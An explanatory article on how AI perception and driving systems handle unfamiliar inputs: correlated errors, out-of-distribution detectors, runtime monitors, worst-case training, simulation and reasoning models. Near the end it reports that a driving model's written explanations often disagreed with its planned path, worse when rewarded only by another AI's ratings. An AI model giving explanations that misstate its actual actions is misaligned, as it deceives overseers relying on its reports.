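Customers who share a model also share its mistakes. Suppose that an online shop uses two moderation services to check its listings, and that each misses 1% of prohibited items. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same item only once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). If the two services run the same model under different brand names, they will miss mostly the same items, and the second check will add almost nothing. In general, the chance that both are wrong is

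p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each service and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 0.5%. The second service then catches only about half of what the first one misses, instead of 99%.

AI services bought from two suppliers can still fail on the same input if both run the same model. The blogger behind Austin's Nerdy Things sent three dashes to Anthropic's own service and to Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting AI models, and got stories back from both because both were running Claude Opus 5.

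Sharing a model also changes who is harmed by its errors. Suppose a company's product name is a glitch token in one model. If a hundred search and shopping assistants each used a different model, only one would describe the product wrongly. If they all used that model, all hundred could, and customers could not catch the error by comparing assistants. The assistants' errors rarely coincide completely, because developers give the same model different instructions, and in the case of the three dashes one extra line changed the result. An advantage of sharing is that a single repair can reach all the model's users.

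Services can fail together even if their models have nothing in common. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected by the Cloudflare outage. A company that used OpenAI's models and kept Anthropic's as a backup could have lost access to both at once because of a database query at Cloudflare.

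## Can a system tell that an input is unfamiliar?

An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers often attach one to a model they have already trained, which is practical because it requires no retraining or change to the model's design, as Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. To set the threshold, engineers score familiar inputs that they kept out of training. If 5% of these score above the threshold, the detector's false alarm rate is 5%.

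An ordinary check is enough to detect unfamiliar inputs when engineers can specify what a normal input looks like, as they could for Cloudflare's feature file. Nobody can do that for camera images, so a detector has to rely on the training examples and what the model learned from them.

### Five ways to score an input

A classifier computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose a classifier has the classes cyclist, pedestrian and car. It gives a photograph of a cyclist logits of 9, 5 and 1, and a photograph of a Onewheel rider logits of 0, 4 and −4. The table shows five common detector scores for the two photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

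| Score | Formula | Cyclist | Onewheel rider | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j) | 0.98 | 0.98 | Low |
| Maximum logit | largest z_k | 9 | 4 | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ_k e^(z_k) | −9.02 | −4.02 | High |
| Distance to stored examples | smallest distance from f to any stored f_i | 1.00 | 3.16 | High |
| Reconstruction error | average of (x − x̂)² over all pixels | 0.0025 | 0.09 | High |

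The maximum softmax probability is the same for both photographs because it depends only on the gaps between the logits. In each case, the other two logits are 4 and 8 below the highest. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on how high the logits are overall, so they differ between the two photographs.

For the distance score, f is the list of features that the network computes just before the logits, and f_i is the same list for a stored training example. If there were only two features, one for wheels and one for walking legs, the Onewheel rider might be at (2, 2) and the nearest stored example, a pedestrian, at (1, 5). The distance is then √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. A popular variant, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from the centre of the nearest class, relative to how widely examples spread around their class centres. It needs little storage because the detector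 doesn't have to keep the examples. However, it assumes that the classes have a simple shape, while searching for the nearest example works for any shape.

The reconstruction error is the difference between an image x and the copy x̂ that a network rebuilds after compressing x. A network that learned to rebuild street scenes should do worse on anything else. Dietterich traces this idea to NavLab, a self-driving van from the early 1990s. Its developer, Dean Pomerleau, gave the van's neural network two outputs: a steering angle and a copy of the camera image. A poor copy suggested that the steering angle was unreliable too. The method is harder to use with deep networks, because a network that is too capable learns to copy even unfamiliar images. Dietterich writes in a slide on the subject that "very few people can get this to work".

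### Missing features and new ones

The maximum logit is a very simple score, but it has often matched or beaten more elaborate ones. Dietterich and his co-author Guyer explain this with what they call the familiarity hypothesis. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features:

z_k = Σ_j w_jk f_j

Most features detect patterns that distinguish the known classes, such as a wheel or a certain ear shape. A new kind of object activates fewer of them, so its logits tend to be low. According to the hypothesis, when a network processes its first image of an elephant, the maximum logit falls only because the elephant's head doesn't activate the features the network has learned, not because the network detects the trunk and tusks as something new.

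This would make the detector miss anything added to a familiar object. If the network has learned to recognize elephants, an elephant with wings still activates all the elephant features and passes as an elephant. The detector would also raise false alarms for familiar objects that are partly hidden, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. The worked example above was therefore too favorable to the maximum logit. A real Onewheel rider looks so much like a pedestrian that the pedestrian logit might be nearly as high as for someone walking.

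To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer first identified which features respond to the object in a photograph and which respond to its background. They blurred only the object and measured how each feature changed. A feature that weakened had been detecting something on the object, while one that strengthened had been responding to the absence of something. They then calculated how much each kind of feature contributed to the maximum logit for images from novel classes. As the hypothesis predicts, the features that contributed most were those that detect a pattern and count in favour of a class. Dietterich reports similar results for vision transformers, a newer type of network.

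The experiment explains one score, but a better score might still detect novelty from the same features. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) measured the room for improvement. Garrepalli trained a network on 80 of the 100 everyday categories in a standard set of small photographs and used the other 20 as novel classes. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.675 for the maximum softmax probability. A nearest-neighbour method scored 0.441, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

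The nearest-neighbour result seems odd, since novel images ought to be further from the stored examples. Dietterich's pictures of the feature space suggest that this happens because training pulls the known classes outwards into separate clusters, while most novel images stay near the middle and so aren't outliers.

Garrepalli then trained an "oracle", a detector that learned from labelled examples of the novel classes, which no real detector would have. Using the same features, it reached only 0.789. Even a perfect scoring rule would therefore have confused many novel images with familiar ones, so the features had to improve. These figures come from a network that is small by today's standards. In later tests, the maximum logit scored between 0.73 and 0.91, according to Dietterich's 2024 summary. Novel classes can still resemble known ones so closely that a model accepts them with high confidence.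 *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for such classes.

### Do these scores measure the right thing?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that changing the scoring rule cannot solve this problem. A network learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart, like the insect classifier that never learned about twigs. Its logits show how unsure it is between those classes, and its features show whether the input is unusual in the ways that distinguish them, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

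In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. The features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. The scores also confused familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Some familiar photographs contain objects from several classes, so a model is rightly unsure which label to give. The logit scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

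Li and colleagues also found that the usual remedies, larger models and broader training data, improve detection only slowly. On a hard test where the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, even an oracle using a very large model's features had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

Another remedy is to train several models and raise an alarm when they disagree. With unlimited familiar data, however, the models would agree on every input, including those from classes absent from that data. More data would therefore make the alarm miss more novel inputs, although such inputs would be just as common.

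Developers can also train a model to give low-confidence predictions for a large collection of unrelated images, a technique called outlier exposure. In the researchers' test, this improved the detection of most kinds of new class but reduced accuracy on known classes in altered conditions by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only for unfamiliar inputs similar to that class's training examples. For example, one network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice.

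A more direct approach is to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution and flag the improbable ones. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

odds that x is novel = (p(novel) / p(familiar)) × (p(x | novel) / p(x | familiar))

A model that learns from familiar data can estimate only p(x | familiar). The probability that an input is novel also depends on how often novel inputs occur and what they look like. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which novel inputs matter. Intuitively, any detector treats some inputs as the most familiar, and the next novel input could be among them.

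Other theorists have asked when a detector can be learned at all. They call a problem learnable if some method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible performance as the training data grows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) continues work that Fang and other colleagues began in 2022. It gives a condition that every learnable case must meet and proves that detection is not learnable in several settings.

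Suppose the cyclists in a detector's training data ride at 3 to 8 metres per second, and electric scooters, a novel class absent from that data, travel at 6 to 12. The detector should flag everything faster than 6 metres per second if scooters are common, but only what is faster than 8 if they are very rare. The training data is identical in both cases, so no method can learn from it which threshold is right. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection is not always learnable even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap.

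These theorems rule out a detector that works for every conceivable surprise, but a car doesn't need one. Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice, and Li and colleagues accept that broad training over many classes generally improves detection. The disagreement is about how much a developer can safely assume about future surprises. It seems reasonable to assume that most unexpected objects on a road will be solid and stand out from the surface. It is much harder to predict how an unfamiliar gesture or traffic arrangement will look.

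### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if novel inputs are rare enough. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is novel and that a detector catches 95% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. Ten million inputs then include 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 499,995 false alarms among the other 9,999,900 inputs, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real.

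This hypothetical detector is also much better than the ones that Li and colleagues tested, which missed most unfamiliar images at the same false alarm rate. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it compares a random unfamiliar input with a random familiar one, regardless of how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

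A camera produces many images of the same object, so engineers can group frames into events. At ten frames a second, ten million frames are about 278 hours of driving, and the detector above would give a false alarm every two seconds. Suppose the car reacts only if the detector flags at least eight of the ten frames in a second. If errors in different frames were independent, a novel object that stayed in view for the whole second would trigger a reaction 98.8% of the time, and a familiar scene would trigger one less than twice in a billion seconds.

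However, errors in neighbouring frames are far from independent. A strange shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next. In the worst case, all ten frames in a second are right or wrong together. The car would get about 50,000 false alerts in the 278 hours, or one every 20 seconds. That is a tenth as many as before, but alerts for real events also merge, so still only about one alert in 5,300 is real. Actual systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The benefit of grouping depends on how quickly a detector's errors change from one frame to the next, which engineers have to measure on real drives.

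Grouping also takes time. A car moving at 20 metres per second covers 20 metres while it collects a second of frames.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as novel. Waymo's search of its driving logs found roughly one unusual event in every 3,000 miles. A detector that judged each mile as a whole, with the same error rates as before, would give about 158 false alarms for each real one. That is still too many for a car to brake hard at every alarm, but it might be tolerable if the car only slowed slightly.

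### Results for street scenes and lidar

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and represents a scene as a cloud of points. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on objects that two versions of a lidar detector had found in nuScenes. They treated nine kinds of object that the standard task leaves out, such as ambulances, as unfamiliar. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar objects that each method missed at a 5% false alarm rate, with the AUROC in brackets.

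| Method | First version of the detector | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 44.6 (0.89) | 46.0 (0.90) |
| Maximum logit | 55.9 (0.86) | 66.9 (0.86) |
| Energy | 73.8 (0.82) | 89.2 (0.79) |
| Training on stretched or shrunken known objects | 37.0 (0.89) | 66.7 (0.84) |
| ALOOD | 37.3 (0.90) | 38.8 (0.91) |

Papers often call the first of these measures a "false positive rate", which makes it easy to mistake misses for false alarms. Even with an AUROC of 0.9, the best methods missed more than a third of the unfamiliar objects. The maximum softmax probability beat the maximum logit here, the reverse of Garrepalli's result, so a developer can't assume that the best score in one setting will be best in another.

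ALOOD, the new method, uses a model trained to match images with captions. It translates the lidar features of each object into that model's representation of text and compares them with sentences such as "This object is a car". If no sentence about a known class fits well, the object is probably unfamiliar. ALOOD needs no examples of unfamiliar objects, and it was the only method to do well with both versions of the detector.

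A second lidar study shows the base-rate problem with real data. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of drives with real hazards and deliberately placed objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards. On the test drives, the maximum logit had a respectable AUROC of 0.845 for individual lidar points. But its average precision, the share of flagged points that are real anomalies across a range of thresholds, was less than 1%.

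The researchers' own method raised the AUROC to 0.993 and the average precision to 61%. It corrects for the network's bias towards common classes and trains on scans that they edited to add artificial bumps to the road surface.

The results for whole objects are weaker. On the test drives, the new method correctly outlined 25.6% of the unfamiliar objects, about the same as the maximum logit's 26.1%. But it raised far fewer false alarms. Under the standard definitions of the published measures, it flagged about 1.5 false objects for every correct one, compared with about 89 for the maximum logit. That is a large practical gain, though a car that relied on the method alone would still miss most of the objects. On the drives that the researchers used for development, the method found 50.5% of the objects, about twice the share it found on the test drives.

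Scores like those in ALOOD are also limited to objects that the detector has already located. Most detectors learn to treat anything outside their classes as background, so an unfamiliar object may never get a score. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They used an image generator to put out-of-place objects, such as animals and household items, into street photographs, and trained a camera-based detector to locate these objects and label them "unknown".

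On a set of photographs of road obstacles, the new detector found 474 of 557 obstacles and made 471 false detections. An older method that scores only what the detector has already located found 16 of them. On a set showing lost objects on roads, the new detector found 1,245 of 1,928 and made 2,565 false detections. These photographs contain unfamiliar objects by design. On an ordinary drive, nearly every image contains none, so false detections would outnumber correct ones by much more.

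### Predicting failure instead of novelty

Unfamiliar inputs often don't cause failures. A car can easily avoid a lorry with bizarre paintwork, and a robot can wipe a table it has never encountered before. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that roboticists should consider how competent the whole robot is in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, a monitor should predict whether the robot is about to fail, so an alarm would serve no purpose if a car mislabelled a Onewheel rider but still left enough room.

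*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checks whether conditions are within the operational design domain (ODD), another whether an image resembles the training data, and the third whether the model is likely to be wrong. The paper cites earlier work which found that novelty is at best a rough guide to error, since models handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on some familiar ones.

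Some monitors look for labels that change or objects that vanish from one frame to the next. Such a monitor could have detected the repeated changes in the label Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. It would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault because the cars recognised the buses. Detecting that fault would have required a monitor that compared the car's movement with the rule about stopped school buses.

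Monitors that predict failures can also encounter cases unlike their training data. A monitor that learns from past failures may not detect a new kind, and one that learns only from successes again measures novelty, but in the robot's behaviour instead of its camera images.

Robots controlled by vision-language-action (VLA) models offer a useful signal of this second kind. A model like π0.5 builds each movement starting from random numbers, so a monitor can run it several times on the same images and compare the results. If the arm would go somewhere different each time, the model probably has no settled plan. The monitor can also compare successive plans. If a robot makes a one-second plan every half second, each plan overlaps the next by half a second, and the two should roughly agree there.

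Neither check is conclusive. Disagreement can be harmless, since there may be two good ways to reach around a cup. A model that relies on a shortcut can also be consistently wrong.

Developers can set the threshold for such a monitor from whole chores instead of single frames. For example, they can record 19 successful runs and use the highest warning score from any of them as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place in the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20 per chore, however many frames the chore takes. But the guarantee fails if conditions change. In an unfamiliar home, even successful runs may have higher scores than the first 19, and the robot might stop far more often than it needs to.

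Language models may help when familiar things appear in a strange combination. Suppose a car is following a lorry loaded with stop signs. An object detector recognises the lorry and the signs, since both are familiar. A model that understands both images and text could infer that the signs are cargo and don't apply to the traffic. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) proposes using reasoning across images and text to prevent failures while a robot is operating.

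Such reasoning can be too slow to run on every frame, so the language model could review only the alerts from a faster detector. In the worst case above, the faster detector gave about 50,000 false alerts and caught 9.5 of ten real events, on average. If the language model dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, about 500 false alerts and 8.6 real ones would remain. One alert in 60 would then be real, instead of one in 5,300, and the car would get about two false alerts an hour. The improvement would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes, or if the language model's answers changed with the wording of its instructions.

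This arrangement would miss the lorry with the stop signs, though. Each object in the scene is familiar, so the faster detector would probably raise no alert, and the scene would never reach the language model. To catch such cases, the language model would also have to check some frames that the faster detector does not flag, perhaps one every few seconds.

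## Can training prepare a system for what it has not seen?

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input, but the system still has to respond to it. To help the system respond correctly, developers can broaden the training data, train for the worst conditions they can think of, simulate unexpected events, or have the model reason about a scene before acting.

### Broader data

The simplest way to make unfamiliar inputs rarer is to train on more kinds of data. A collection of several hundred million web images probably includes foggy streets, blurred photographs and a few Onewheels, so these are no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on it.

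It is hard to tell whether large models have become better at handling unfamiliar inputs or whether fewer inputs are unfamiliar to them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the kinds of damage that the older ImageNet-C test adds to photographs. They found examples easily, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle unfamiliar inputs.

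*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) separated the two explanations using CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The researchers trained one version on 57 million photographs, leaving out drawings, paintings and other artistic renditions. It correctly labelled 39.7% of test photographs but only 17.8% of renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

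The gap did not close as the training set grew. Models trained only on photographs, whether 4 million or 57 million, were generally about 40% as accurate on renditions as models trained on an equally large mixture. The photographs did help a little, because models trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

Tests with newly invented kinds of damage are more encouraging. Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures, and tested how well 58 models and 19 people sorted the distorted pictures into 16 broad categories. The best models matched or beat the best people, who would have won easily a few years earlier. But one large model was right on 99.8% of undamaged pictures and only 24.6% of those covered in "stickers" cut from other images. It reached 67.4% after training on the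 same distortions, so the pictures still contained plenty of usable information.

These results are compatible because the CLIP experiment removed one style from the training data, while the best models in the second test were trained on many styles. Training on more varied images may therefore help with a new kind of image when training on more images of the same kind does not.

A related question is whether robustness is anything more than ordinary accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For many shifts, the results lay almost exactly on a line:

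Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and the line's slope a and intercept b depend on the shift. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 78% on shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 97%. Using a different network, training for longer or adding data of the same kind changed a model's accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but the two accuracies still fell on the same line.

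Models that were more accurate on ordinary data were not always more accurate on shifted data. Among models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

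Results for newer models are also mixed. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attributes the better results of some models on shifted data to higher ordinary accuracy, not greater robustness. But *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) compared four vision-language models that all scored between 92.5% and 94.2% on clean inputs. Under stress, which included blurred images and misleading documents, their scores ranged from 41.3% to 59.9%. A developer choosing between them on ordinary accuracy alone could easily have missed the most robust one.

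For robots, the variety of environments and objects again seems to matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that performance in new environments improved steadily with the number of training environments and objects. It found no such clear pattern for the number of demonstrations when the environments and objects stayed the same. π0.5 likewise improved as Physical Intelligence added homes to its training data.

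However, adding more data brings diminishing returns. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) found an average power-law exponent of −0.276 across 131 studies of data size. If error follows that curve, doubling the data cuts error by about 17%, and cutting error to a tenth takes about 4,200 times as much data.

Rare events are even harder to collect by simply driving further. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 8,000 hours of driving, or over 400,000 kilometres. If unusual events were as common there as in Waymo's logs, about one kilometre in 3,000, the whole collection would contain only about 130 kilometres of them. Developers therefore search for such events and add them to the training data, but they first have to decide what to search for. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier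 work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on the training distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model whose error is lowest under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ]

θ is the model's adjustable numbers, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how wrong an answer is), and E_Q is the average over inputs x and right answers y drawn from the distribution Q. The designer chooses the set 𝒬. In the most common version, group DRO, the designer divides the training data into groups, and 𝒬 contains every mixture of them. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group.

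Suppose 95% of a car's training images show clear weather and 5% show flooding, and that training can produce either of two models. The figures are invented.

| Model | Error in clear weather | Error in flooding | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45% | 30% |
| B | 3% | 6% | 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 6 = 3.15% | 6% |

Ordinary training selects A, and worst-group training selects B. B makes more mistakes overall but only a fifth as many in floods. A makes fewer mistakes on average as long as flooding makes up less than about 7.7% of the images, so a developer who expects a much wetter city has a good reason to prefer B. The right choice also depends on how harmful each mistake is, which simple error rates don't measure.

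Worst-group training protects the car no matter how common flooding becomes, but it does not protect it from wildfire smoke, because the training groups include only clear weather and flooding. Even if A were wrong on 10% of smoky images and B on 40%, the method would still select B.

The designer also cannot solve this by putting every conceivable distribution into 𝒬. For any model that is ever wrong, one of those distributions would consist entirely of inputs it gets wrong, so its worst-case error would be 100%. The method could not choose between such models. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns more generally that an overly broad set leads to pessimistic models optimised for implausible conditions. It adds that a group with many wrong labels can disrupt training, because the group's loss stays high however good the model is.

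Group DRO can work well when the groups are right. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that it failed at first with large networks, because they can fit every training example and leave no errors in any group for the method to correct. The researchers had to limit the fit by either stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

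Labelling the groups takes work, but newer methods can partly avoid it. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a test in which most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was 57.3%. Kumar altered the training images and noted which ones the trained model then classified differently, since these were more likely to show a bird against the less common background. Retraining with more weight on these images raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the groups were labelled. The training data still had to include some such images.

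Special training methods have a weaker record when the training data contain no examples of the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of them. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) discusses that comparison and attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing.

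These methods may still help when data is scarce, as it is for rare events. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested two such methods on coloured digits whose colour was a misleading clue. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% accuracy under changed conditions, and the better of the two methods reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 91.5%. But colour is an unusually simple shortcut, and according to the paper, such methods will probably be less effective when the misleading clue is subtle.

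### Simulated surprises

If real surprises are too rare or dangerous to collect, developers can simulate them. The classic technique is domain randomisation, which trains a model in a simulator that randomly changes lighting, textures, friction, object weights and other settings between runs. The aim is for the real world to resemble one more variation. Unlike worst-case training, domain randomisation usually minimises the average error across these settings.

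The limits of each setting still matter. A robot trained with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0 has practised on many floors, but not on ice with a coefficient of 0.1.

Generative world models can vary much more than a list of settings allows. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model, which had learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera images and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or change how the car drives to see what would have happened. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a tumbleweed the size of a car.

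An engineer who requests an elephant has already foreseen elephants, but the world model fills in details that the engineer did not specify, such as how the animal moves and what the traffic behind it does. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation, so Waymo can use events that its own engineers would never have imagined, provided that somebody has filmed them. The simulations would still have missed Covid-19, Dietterich's example of something outside everyone's knowledge.

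Simulations of strange scenes are also the hardest to check for realism. Waymo can compare simulated lidar of a normal street with plenty of real recordings, but it probably has few or no recordings of a tornado. A car trained on a simulated tornado might learn to respond to a flaw in the simulation instead of to the storm.

A company can foresee a hazard, and even simulate it, without solving it. One of Waymo's simulated scenes was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About two months later, one of its cars drove into deep floodwater on a faster road. Waymo has not said whether it trained its driving software on simulated floods, so the accident doesn't show that such training fails.

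People who think training can prepare a system for what it has not seen usually argue that varied practice teaches general skills, and there is some evidence for this. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube entirely in a simulator whose conditions varied at random. The real hand could still turn the cube, though less well, when researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together. The simulator had included neither condition. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that training vision-language models on more varied misleading clues also helped them with misleading clues that were absent from the training examples, but made them less accurate on ordinary examples.

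However, CLIP did not learn to recognise drawings well from tens of millions of varied photographs. Training probably generalises best to surprises that require the same response as the variations practised. For example, a glove and a slippery cube both require the hand to correct its grip, and an elephant and a fallen sofa both require a car to go around something large. But practice at going around large obstacles is unlikely to help a car interpret a police officer's unfamiliar gesture.

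Little public evidence shows whether gains from these newer driving simulators carry over to the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA claims that its driving model's improvements in simulation did carry over, citing a test car that drove through complex city traffic without human intervention. This shows that the model can drive a real car, but testing the claim requires comparing two versions of the model to see whether the one that did better in simulation also does better on the road.

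### Reasoning before acting

A model that can reason might handle a new situation by combining things it learned in training. Alpamayo-R1 is a vision-language-action (VLA) model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. At a building site, for example, it might write that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. The explanation then influences the path it plans for roughly the next six seconds.

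To teach it this, NVIDIA prepared 700,000 video clips with explanations, most of which were generated automatically. The labelling model had to find the causes of each decision in the two seconds before it, so that no explanation relied on something the driver could not have known yet.

In the main test, the model proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. In difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres for a version that planned a path without writing anything and 0.868 metres for one that wrote out its reasoning, an improvement of about 12%. In ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%. A version that named its manoeuvres without giving reasons had an error of 0.928 metres in the difficult scenes, so naming manoeuvres alone gave about half of the improvement there.

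NVIDIA also let the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes. With reasoning, it left the road in 11% of them (about eight scenes), compared with 17% (about 13) without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%. NVIDIA describes this as a 25% reduction, but it amounts to roughly one scene, well within the reported margin of error. The distance driven between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres, but it barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87, when NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault. The other vehicles and pedestrians followed recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

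Xu and colleagues turned Waymo's collection of rare events into a test, and results from several teams are available. For each scene, human raters score three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model that stays close enough to a rated path earns that path's full score, and it loses points quickly if it strays further. At higher speeds, the model's position after three seconds can be up to one metre to the side of the rated path without losing points. At 1.3 metres, a path rated 10 is worth only about 5 (10 × 0.1^0.3). The table shows six entries from 2025.

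| Model | Reasons in words first? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |

Poutine, a reasoning model, came first, but reasoning gave no consistent advantage. Its training also used the test's own scoring rule as the reward, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

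The scores are also less reassuring than they look, because even a car that turns the wrong way scores at least 4. If the best path in every scene were worth 10, a model that planned the best path in two thirds of the scenes and got the minimum score in the rest would average 8.0. The test also only compares planned paths with rated ones, so it doesn't measure how a model drives after making a mistake.

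Newer tests also contain few extreme cases. *nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 clips of unusual driving, but only 0.4% of them, or about 80, are in its highest band of difficulty. In 81.3% of the clips, the car needs to respond, for example by yielding or slowing down, but there is no immediate danger of a collision.

Step-by-step reasoning can also make results worse. In *OODBench* (2026), it lowered a Gemini model's accuracy from 77.3% to 68.6% on the easier set of unfamiliar images, although it raised accuracy from 57.0% to 68.9% on the harder set.

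Reasoning also takes time. Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to produce a path with reasoning and 29 without it. In the extra 70 milliseconds, the model can generate about 40 tokens, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.4 metres. That delay seems acceptable in return for better planning. But at the same rate, an explanation ten times as long would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 14 metres. NVIDIA suggests that future models could reason only in difficult or ambiguous scenes, but the car would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

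The stated reasons don't always match the actions. NVIDIA measured how often the manoeuvre in the explanation agreed with the planned path, and counted an explanation as a mismatch if its software could not interpret it. After the model had learned from examples, the two agreed 62% of the time. In one case, the model wrote that the car would stop and then accelerate, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never moved off again.

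NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. When the reward depended only on another AI model's rating of the explanations, their quality rose from 3.1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale, but agreement between the explanations and the path fell to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 85%.

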